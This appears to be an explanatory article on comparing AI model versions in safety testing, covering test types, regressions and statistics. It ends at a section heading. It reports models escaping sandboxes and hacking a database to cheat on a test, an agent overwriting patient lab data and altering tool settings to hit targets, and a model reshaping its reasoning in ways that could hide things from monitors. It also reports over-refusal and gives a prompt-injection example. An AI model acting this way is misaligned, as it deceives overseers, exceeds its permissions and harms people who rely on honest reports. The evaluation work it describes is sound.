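# Comparing successive AI model versions when safety-test results are mixed

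## How a new model is tested against the one it replaces

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training on text, code and other data. A model version is one fixed set of parameters. Developers replace versions often. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Before each release, the developer runs safety tests on the new version and compares its scores with those of its predecessor. The results are often mixed. A new model may give less help to someone planning an attack but refuse more harmless questions, or respect its limits better but be harder to monitor. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to release it.

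Mixed results arise partly because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters, so a developer cannot change one behaviour without affecting others. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses will probably also refuse some harmless questions about viruses. OpenAI saw this pattern with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 and compared throughout with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled dangerous biology requests more safely than Sol but refused harmless ones slightly more often.

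Other changes appear in areas the developer did not target. Anthropic did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for hacking, and attributed whatever hacking skill the model had to its general ability. Astra became far better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reading that reasoning. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released the model, though it was fairly confident that its grading had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. The company had also changed many things at once. Its alignment work alone ranged from the mix of data in early training to the grading in reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns by trial and reward.

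### What the tests measure

The simplest test is to ask the model for something harmful. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a routine in which evaluators send dangerous or abusive requests and check whether the model refuses, offers a safe alternative or helps. A higher share of safe replies is a good sign. OpenAI builds its harder test sets around real conversations that its existing models handled poorly, so a 5% failure rate on those sets does not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. Single-question tests also miss users who start innocently and gradually shift the context. In November 2026, Anthropic called for more testing over whole conversations.

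A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful-request test, so developers also measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, such as a student's question about how vaccines train the immune system. In biology, OpenAI reports the share of harmless requests that the model does not wrongly refuse, so higher is again better. If a developer reports the share refused instead, lower is better. Over-refusal can also raise scores on other tests. When the smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted attacks better than older models, OpenAI cautioned that some of the higher scores might reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

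Jailbreaks are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, for instance by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. OpenAI keeps a fixed set, which attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, and measures how often the new model refuses. It also runs a test in which attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is much harder than resisting a single attempt, because a model that resists 99% of attacks would resist all of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

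In a prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in material the model will read, and the user is usually the victim. For example, white text on a web page might instruct a shopping assistant to send the customer's card details elsewhere. OpenAI counts how often the model resists, so a higher figure is better. The reverse is true for Gray Swan, a firm that tests models for prompt injection, because it counts successful attacks.

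Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. They matter most for agents, which are models that act through tools as well as replying. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models cheated on a hacking test by escaping from their isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosted the answers. OpenAI then built a test from very hard hacking exercises, planted a second target nearby that a well-behaved agent should leave alone, and counted the runs that attacked it. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping, in a deliberately weak sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*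 (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. A lower rate is better, but a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

A capability test measures what a model can do, whether or not it would normally do it. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra 22 challenges in breaking through the kind of software that guards its own internal systems, and counted the successes. A higher score on such a test is not a failure, because being able to find a flaw is not misbehavior, and defenders need the same skill to patch flaws. But greater capability makes failures elsewhere more serious and gives safeguards more to prevent, since a jailbreak that yields little from a weak model may yield a working attack from a strong one.

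Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity. Capability scores can understate what a model knows if refusals count as wrong answers. Astra scored 63% on a set of questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, and 90% when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

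Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI has the model perform a task, shows the monitor the reasoning, the actions or both, and asks it what happened. The score, where higher is better, combines the share of misbehaviour cases that the monitor catches with the share of clean cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. In a companion test, OpenAI tells the model to write its reasoning in an odd way, such as alternating capital and small letters. Failure is the better result, because a model that can shape its reasoning on demand might also be able to hide things from a monitor.

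One result of each kind, all from OpenAI's own tests of Sol and Astra, already makes a mixed record:

| Kind of test | What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Good news if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Safe replies to the gravest biology requests (0 to 1) | 0.943 | 0.998 | Higher |
| Over-refusal | Harmless biology requests not wrongly refused (0 to 1) | 0.989 | 0.978 | Higher |
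| Jailbreaks | Hacking-related jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% | Higher |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions resisted | 96.23% | 99.79% | Higher |
| Propensity | Runs that attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% | Lower |
| Capability | Software challenges broken | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | Neither: safeguards must do more |
| Monitorability | Orders to reshape its reasoning obeyed, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments) | 16.1% | 60.9% | Lower |

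### The bare model and the model with its safeguards

Most people use a model together with its safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* lists training for good behaviour alongside these protections, and OpenAI treats trained refusals as one layer of its defence. Because refusals are part of the model and the other layers are not, a developer can test the model with or without those layers, and the two tests can give quite different comparisons with the predecessor.

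OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, gave them ambiguous instructions and many chances to make mistakes, and counted the runs that ended in outcomes such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. Without the default policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user, the older model, Sol, went wrong in 18.8% of runs and the new one, Astra, in 3.4%. With the policy, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%, so the new model's advantage shrank from about 15 percentage points to 5. The figures without the policy are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether training improved the model, while those with it are more useful to a customer who wants to know what will change when they switch. OpenAI runs its tests of harmful requests without safeguards, so that the model's own behaviour has to meet the standard, and turns the safeguards on when it searches for new jailbreaks.

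Anthropic releases one underlying model as Mythos to vetted organisations and, with stricter safeguards, as Fable to everyone else. When Fable's classifiers block a request about hacking or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. A hacking test of Fable is therefore partly a test of the older model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored much like Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger and much like the older Claude Opus 4.8 where they did. The safeguards also change between versions. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 in early use.

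Safeguards outside a model can also compensate for regressions in it. Mythos 5 showed some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and some weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic largely addressed these by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on claude.ai, and left retraining for later versions. People who use the model through another company's product would not automatically get those instructions.

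For capability tests, developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's guardrails. These give a better idea of what an attacker could obtain if the guardrails failed. They are also risky to run, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had no guardrails.

### From checkpoint to release

Developers start testing a model long before it is finished, using checkpoints, which are copies of its parameters saved during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During the research stage, models run in sandboxes with no live internet access. OpenAI also advises developers to track whether models recognise tests during reinforcement learning and to set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How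 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Astra went through a version of this sequence while OpenAI was still tightening it. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. It strengthened its safeguards and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, OpenAI ran alignment tests that could block wide use, and then restricted its use for a period.

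Most of the numbers come from automated tests. To estimate how Astra would behave in daily work, OpenAI's researchers took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had Sol and Astra each redo only the last turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor then graded the results and raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra.

Red-teamers, people who try to make a model or its safeguards fail, look for failures that the fixed tests miss. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming drew on Astra's reasoning and on confidential safeguard policies, neither of which an ordinary attacker can see. The teams reran old jailbreaks to see whether any worked again and searched for new ones, and OpenAI added protections against those they found. Four private organisations also attacked the model with its safeguards in place, using both human experts and automated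 methods. Their interface showed which stage of the safeguards had stopped an attempt.

Outside specialists tested for particular risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra's alignment and the abilities that might let it evade monitoring. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, SecureBio covered biology, Irregular covered hacking, and Gray Swan covered prompt injection. Apollo had only three days, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Kumari notes that much of the testing across the industry still happens inside the companies.

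OpenAI makes the decision itself, and the framework gives outside testers no vote. Staff write an internal report on the safeguards, including details that the company withholds from the public because they could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a release needs. Top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

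The developer releases the model with a system card, a public report on its testing, risks and safeguards. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* compares the original idea to a nutrition label listing training data and architecture, and finds that the cards are now mostly about safety. OpenAI dated Astra's card the day of release and revised it on three later days that month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. Smaller updates get their own entries, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several from October 2026.

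OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises Astra's card in seven points. Astra did better than Sol on jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment, did worse on monitorability, and crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not combine these results into a total, and probably could not have, because a percentage of refused prompts, a count of flags and a crossed threshold share no unit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described how Anthropic makes judgements about risk thresholds: it gathers a bunch of data, "and then we vibe". He thought the decisions were mostly good. A developer must still decide whether each group of users gets the model, but it can limit access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

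## What counts as a regression, and how common regressions are

A regression is a worse result for a new model than for its predecessor on the same safety test, run under the same conditions. If the test measures how often an unwanted behaviour appears, the new model has regressed when it shows that behaviour in a larger share of its runs. OpenAI publishes fresh scores for its older models beside each new model's scores. It warns against comparing these with scores in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing.

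People also call it a regression when a new model fails a single case that an earlier version passed, or when it fails in a way that no existing test covers. Comparing failure rates can miss both.

### Averages and single cases

Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to two models. The predecessor refuses 900 of them and the new model refuses 940, so the failure rate falls from 10% to 6%. The individual requests might break down like this:

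| | New model refuses | New model helps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor refused | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Predecessor helped | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model correctly refuses 900 of 1,000 test requests and its successor correctly refuses 940. If the successor repaired 80 failures and introduced 40, then 40 of its 60 failures are negative flips, which are cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The change in the failure rate is the number of negative flips minus the number of repairs, divided by the number of cases. Here that is (40 − 80) / 1,000, or −4 percentage points. But these totals are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 60, so a developer has to keep the result of every case for both models to know how many there were.

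The term comes from research on backward-compatible updates, which are meant to replace a model without breaking what already works for its users. In their 2021 work on positive-congruent training, Yan and colleagues trained image classifiers to correct the old model's mistakes without misclassifying images it had classified correctly. Apple's MUSCLE study addressed the same problem in language models in 2024.

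Researchers have since counted flips in safety tests too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent will break ethical, legal or safety rules to reach a performance target. The researchers compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model over 80 runs each. The larger model misbehaved in 10 runs where the smaller one had behaved, and behaved in 4 where the smaller one had not. For two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the counts were 1 and 13. In both families, 14 of the 80 outcomes differed, but the larger model's failure rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for gpt-oss and 15 points lower for Qwen3.6. These comparisons are between sizes, not generations, but they show that the change in failure rate can understate how many outcomes changed.

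The same study suggests one way that greater ability produces negative flips. The smaller gpt-oss model tended to run the tools it was given and accept their output. The larger one read the tools' source code, found adjustable settings, and changed them to reach the target.

Some researchers have tried to rule out regressions in advance. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the old model's parameters in which every model's average error on the old task stays within a chosen limit. If an update falls outside the region, they move it to a nearby point inside. They tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages. Because the guarantee covers only average error, a model inside the region can still have negative flips.

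### Failures that no test covers

A model that gains new abilities can also fail in new ways. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that work with both text and images, on tasks that included combining several pictures into one. Two harmless pictures and a harmless instruction can together yield a harmful image, and no earlier benchmark had tested for this systematically. GPT-5 produced harmful output in 34.8% of the picture-combining tasks, compared with 6.2% of the text-only tasks. If a model's predecessor could not combine pictures, the developer has no earlier score to compare with a figure like 34.8%, and the older text tests may not reveal the problem.

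If a new model fails in a way that its predecessor avoided only because it lacked the ability, whether to call this a regression is partly a matter of definition. But people who switch to the new model face a new risk, so whoever decides on the release should count it. If the predecessor could have failed in the same way, the developer can run the new test on both models. OpenAI did this with its planted-target test, which only the older model, Sol, failed.

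### How regression testing works

Software engineers have long kept tests for bugs they have fixed and rerun those tests whenever the program changes. AI developers do something similar with past failures, because retraining can bring an old failure back. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that even well-meant updates can make a model forget what it learned or drift out of alignment, and that rechecking everything after each update is often too slow or expensive.

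A case enters the suite when someone finds a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Four private organisations also looked for universal jailbreaks over more than a month, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on its own automated searches.

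The developer then reproduces the failure. To rerun the test later, the developer needs the exact prompt, the tools the model had, the safeguards that were switched on and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. A good rule measures what the attacker gained, because some jailbreaks get past the refusals but make the model worse at the task. OpenAI therefore tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated searches on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

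The developer then repairs the problem and retests. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the same jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further protections were added. The developer can then add the attack to the suite and run it against every later version.

OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from previous testing periods on Astra with its safeguards on, and found no material regressions. The old hacking jailbreaks no longer led to a working exploit on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI also tried systematic variations, since a fix can block one exact wording and miss a paraphrase, and none of those produced an exploit either. These results apply to the model and safeguards together, so a model that had become easier to jailbreak could still have passed if the safeguards included a better classifier. However, OpenAI's separate tests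 of the model without safeguards suggest that Astra itself had become harder to jailbreak.

A test suite is launch-blocking when the developer decides beforehand that a failed case stops the release until someone fixes it. A model's answers to the same prompt can vary between runs, so the developer may have to repeat each case and decide how many failures to tolerate. OpenAI's use of the word "material" allows for small failures. The company's alignment tests before wide internal use of Astra were blocking in this sense. The jailbreak reruns informed the release decision as part of the safeguards report.

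Reruns can show that a known failure has come back, but a clean result is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks of Astra that the reruns had missed. OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and block the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported, but the institute still expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

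### How often new versions do worse

ODCV-Bench is the broadest direct comparison of successive versions. Li and colleagues tested nine current models and their 2025 predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30. MiniMax M2.7 treated the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them. Each scenario has two forms, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only gives it an incentive to do so, which makes up to 80 runs per model. A panel of AI judges scores each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as misalignment.

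| Model family | Versions compared | Misaligned runs, old → new | Average severity, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | 1.56 → 2.56 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | 1.76 → 1.67 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | 1.47 → 1.34 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | 1.96 → 0.92 |
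| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | 1.68 → 1.37 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | 1.49 → 1.18 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% → 43.8% | 2.35 → 1.82 |

The misalignment rate rose in four families and fell in five. The only changes distinguishable from sampling noise were the rises for Grok (22.8 points, 95% confidence interval 11.3 to 34.8) and GPT (14.9 points, 95% confidence interval 4.9 to 26.2). The severity results were better, with average severity rising in only two families and falling in seven. The falls for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini were distinguishable from noise. Kimi and the smaller Qwen misbehaved slightly more often than their predecessors but less severely on average, so whether they count as regressions depends on the measure used.

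Some of the pairs also skip versions. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between the two GPT models in the table, so the 14.9-point rise may have built up over several releases.

The benchmark has other limits. The scenarios are artificial, and almost half concern health care. The researchers ran each version of a scenario only once per model, at the setting that makes a model's answers least random. No human checked the judges' scores, although at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was misaligned in 96.5% of cases. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test and a way to compare versions, and say it cannot estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

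Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, followed one family for longer, attacking four generations of Gemma with a program that evolves jailbreaks. Gemma is Google's series of open-weight models. The program starts from 400 harmful requests and combines them with tactics such as role-play and encodings such as Base64. It keeps the best attack found for each combination of tactic, encoding and type of harm, and mutates and recombines those attacks over 200 rounds. Mitra ran the search three times per model, with a different random seed each time. An attack counted as successful if a small AI judge classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal.

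Attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. All three searches against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three searches per model are too few for statistical significance. If two models were equally safe, one model's three results would all exceed the other's by chance in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time. The pattern also appeared when Mitra sent the 400 requests without the evolved disguises, with success rates of 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% for Gemma 1 through 4.

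Gemma 4 had the lowest average attack success rate, but it did not improve in every category. Attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded 47% of the time against Gemma 2, 83% against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4. For misinformation, the rates were 17%, 80% and 53%. A developer moving straight from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4 would therefore see a lower overall rate and a large regression on misinformation, though the 53% figure varied widely between searches.

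Mitra also replayed each generation's attacks on the other three and found that old attacks rarely carried over. Attacks evolved against other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A developer that had saved its Gemma 2 attacks as a regression suite and rerun them on Gemma 3 would have seen success fall from 19.0% to well under 10%. It might have concluded that the new model was safer, although a fresh search for attacks indicated that it was probably less safe.

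The cause and the exact figures are both uncertain. The models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, so size may explain some of the differences between them. Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and did much better. The judge's labels may also be unreliable, since a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels that Mitra rechecked.

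Over a longer period and many more models, the trend looks better. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed. The models violated medical ethics in 6.3% to 98.1% of cases, and newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one and 0 would mean no relationship.

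This fits with the regressions in ODCV-Bench and Gemma. A correlation of −0.612 is strong but leaves many exceptions. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped scatter, the newer of two models picked at random would be the less safe one more than a quarter of the time. Violations also declined more steadily for Claude and GPT than for Gemini and Qwen. A customer who replaces a model from early 2024 with one from 2026 can reasonably expect fewer violations on a test like this, but a customer who moves up a single version has much less reason to expect an improvement.

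Although the study is large, it tested only direct harmful instructions, without jailbreak attempts, and relied mainly on GPT models to write the instructions and judge the replies. Larger open-weight models were also safer, though release date still mattered after the researchers controlled for size. They also measured over-refusal with harmless versions of the same instructions. Among Claude models, those with fewer violations tended to refuse harmless instructions more often, so a model can improve on the main measure while regressing on over-refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions.

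Developers' system cards show similarly mixed results. On eight categories of difficult harmful requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on four, the same on one and lower on three. Of these three declines, OpenAI singled out only the one on gore, from 0.800 to 0.708. Sol was also slightly worse at avoiding overwriting users' data (0.83 against 0.88), and it went beyond what the user intended more often in coding tasks, although OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low.

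In biology, Sol and Astra each regressed on the measure that the other improved. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for safe replies to the most serious requests fell from 0.958 to 0.943, while the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse rose from 0.917 to 0.989. With Astra, the first score rose and the second fell.

Counting regressions in system cards is a poor way to compare developers. A company that reports results in 40 categories will tend to show more declines than one that reports five, even if their models are equally safe. A release with no reported regressions may have had fewer tests.

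### Google's comparisons with the previous model

Google has reported safety results for its Gemini models as changes from the previous model, which made a regression easy to see in 2025. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text-to-text safety, which measures how often the model's written replies break Google's safety policies. It did 9.6% worse on image-to-text safety, where the prompt includes an image. Google attributed the regressions partly to false positives, but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced prohibited content when users explicitly asked for it. The article connects the results to a tension between following instructions and enforcing policy. A model that follows instructions more closely may also comply with more requests that it should decline.

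Readers can't tell much about how safe either model is from the change in violation rate alone. A rise of 4.1 percentage points makes violations about five times as common if the rate started at 1%, but only about 14% more common if it started at 30%. If the 4.1% is a relative change, a rate of 30% would rise only to about 31.2%. A model can also improve and still misbehave often. On ODCV-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's misalignment rate was 11.8 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, but it still misbehaved in 43.8% of runs.

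Later cards name the earlier model each version builds on. It is Gemini 3 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and Gemini 3.5 Flash in its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published in July. The company says it may update a card with new evaluations as it improves or revises the model. New versions also arrive quickly. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' published documents, found Gemini 3.8 Flash on Google's list of models by September 3. Anyone who skips versions would have to add up the changes from several cards, which works only if Google kept the tests and grading the same throughout.

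## Whether a difference between two scores is real

A safety test uses a small sample of the prompts that a model might receive, so two equally safe models will rarely get exactly the same score. Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to two models. The old one fails on 30 (3.0%) and the new one on 42 (4.2%). The new model may be less safe, or the developer may have happened to choose prompts that suited the old model, in which case a different 1,000 might have shown no difference.

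*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic, is the usual starting point for choosing between these explanations. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one draw to another. For a failure rate p on n prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.54 percentage points for the old model and 0.63 for the new one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, which gives 1.9% to 4.1% for the old model and 3.0% to 5.4% for the new one. If the developer drew new prompts and repeated the calculation many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate.

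The overlap between these two intervals does not settle whether the scores really differ, so the developer needs to test the difference itself. If the results came from two separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.54² + 0.63²), or about 0.83 points. Dividing the 1.2-point rise by this figure gives a z-score of about 1.4. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time (a p-value of 0.15). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true difference.

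### Running both models on the same prompts

That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so comparing the models prompt by prompt cancels out much of the variation in difficulty.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 943 | 27 | 970 |
| Old model fails | 15 | 15 | 30 |
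| Total | 958 | 42 | 1,000 |

Both models passed 943 prompts and both failed 15, so these 958 prompts don't help show which model is safer. McNemar's test uses only the other 42, which are 27 negative flips and 15 repairs. If the models were equally safe, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 21 to 21. Here z is (27 − 15)/√(27 + 15), or about 1.85, and the p-value is about 0.06. An exact version of the test, which counts coin-toss outcomes and so suits small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

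The paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to +2.5 points, compared with −0.4 to +2.8 for separate samples. Miller calls this gain in precision "free", since even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) states that the precision of a paired comparison depends on how many items change, not on the size of the test. Suppose the models had failed 26 prompts in common, with 16 negative flips and 4 repairs. The totals would still be 30 and 42, but z would be 2.7 and the regression would be clearly significant. The two failure rates don't show how many results changed, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

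### Noise from the model and from related prompts

Later work has mostly studied the sources of noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In paired comparisons across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. A developer can reduce prediction noise by running each prompt several times and averaging the results.

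Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging can't replace new prompts, because ten answers to each of 100 prompts still cover only 100 prompts.

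Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, unless the developer wants to study the model at that lower setting, because the change alters the model's behaviour and can shift the noise elsewhere. In a safety test, it could also hide failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten at its normal temperature may never give it at temperature zero, but users at the normal temperature would still encounter it.

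Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a single model's score. In the invented example, the rule gives 0.54 points, less than the actual 0.65. The rule suggests that Sol's decline on gore in the GPT-5.6 system card would be significant if the test had at least about 75 prompts, and that its smaller decline on the gravest biology requests would be significant with about 700. These figures are rough because the rule may not hold for safety tests.

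A safety test may also contain related prompts, such as several paraphrases of one request or the same jailbreak wrapped around many requests, and a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions, called clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error about three times as large. If the 1,000 prompts in the invented test were 100 requests in ten wordings each, the standard error could also be up to about three times as large, and the evidence of a regression would be very weak.

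A developer can check for noise directly by testing an unchanged model twice. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes this check, called a null test, a routine step and cites earlier work in which GPT models gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. The two models in the invented test differ on 4.2% of prompts, so a single model run twice could produce as many changed results. Some of the 27 negative flips may therefore disappear on a second run, so the evidence for a regression is that they outnumber the 15 flips in the other direction.

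Kaplan also measured how much noise came from the AI judge that graded the answers. In tests of two small open-weight models, most of the noise came from the models themselves, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, shows how to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in test scores.

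### What "no significant regression" means

The developer in the example could truthfully report no statistically significant regression, because the p-value is 0.06. But the new model failed 40% more often in the test, and the interval includes a rise of up to 2.5 points, which would nearly double the old failure rate. The interval also includes a tiny improvement, so the result suggests a regression but doesn't establish one.

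The test was also too small to detect a regression of this size reliably. If the true rise were 1.2 points, a test with 1,000 prompts and this level of disagreement would find it significant only about 46% of the time, a probability statisticians call the test's power. With 250 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would widen to between −1.3 and +3.7 points, and the test would be even less likely to detect the rise. If a developer treats "not significant" as a pass, a model that has regressed is therefore more likely to pass a smaller test.

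OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than Sol on disallowed requests that combined text and images, but did worse on hateful content. It said this regression was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. Astra may still handle this content less safely than Sol, since a small test could miss even a large regression. To judge that, a reader needs the confidence interval for the difference, or at least the number of prompts and how many results changed in each direction.

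Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, reported a non-significant result that deserved attention. They compared a model with and without a safety wrapper, a set of instructions and filters placed around it. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the wrapper repaired 4 failures and introduced 10, which gives a p-value of 0.18. But the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.0% to 13.3%, and harmful replies increased on every benchmark of harmful requests. On new prompts, the model again did worse with the same version of the wrapper than without it (7.1% against 4.5%). That difference wasn't significant either, but the two results together are better evidence of a real difference than either one alone.

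Kaplan recommends that anyone who finds no change also say how large a change the test could have missed. For the invented test, the developer would report that the failure rate may have risen by as much as 2.5 points.

### The non-inferiority test

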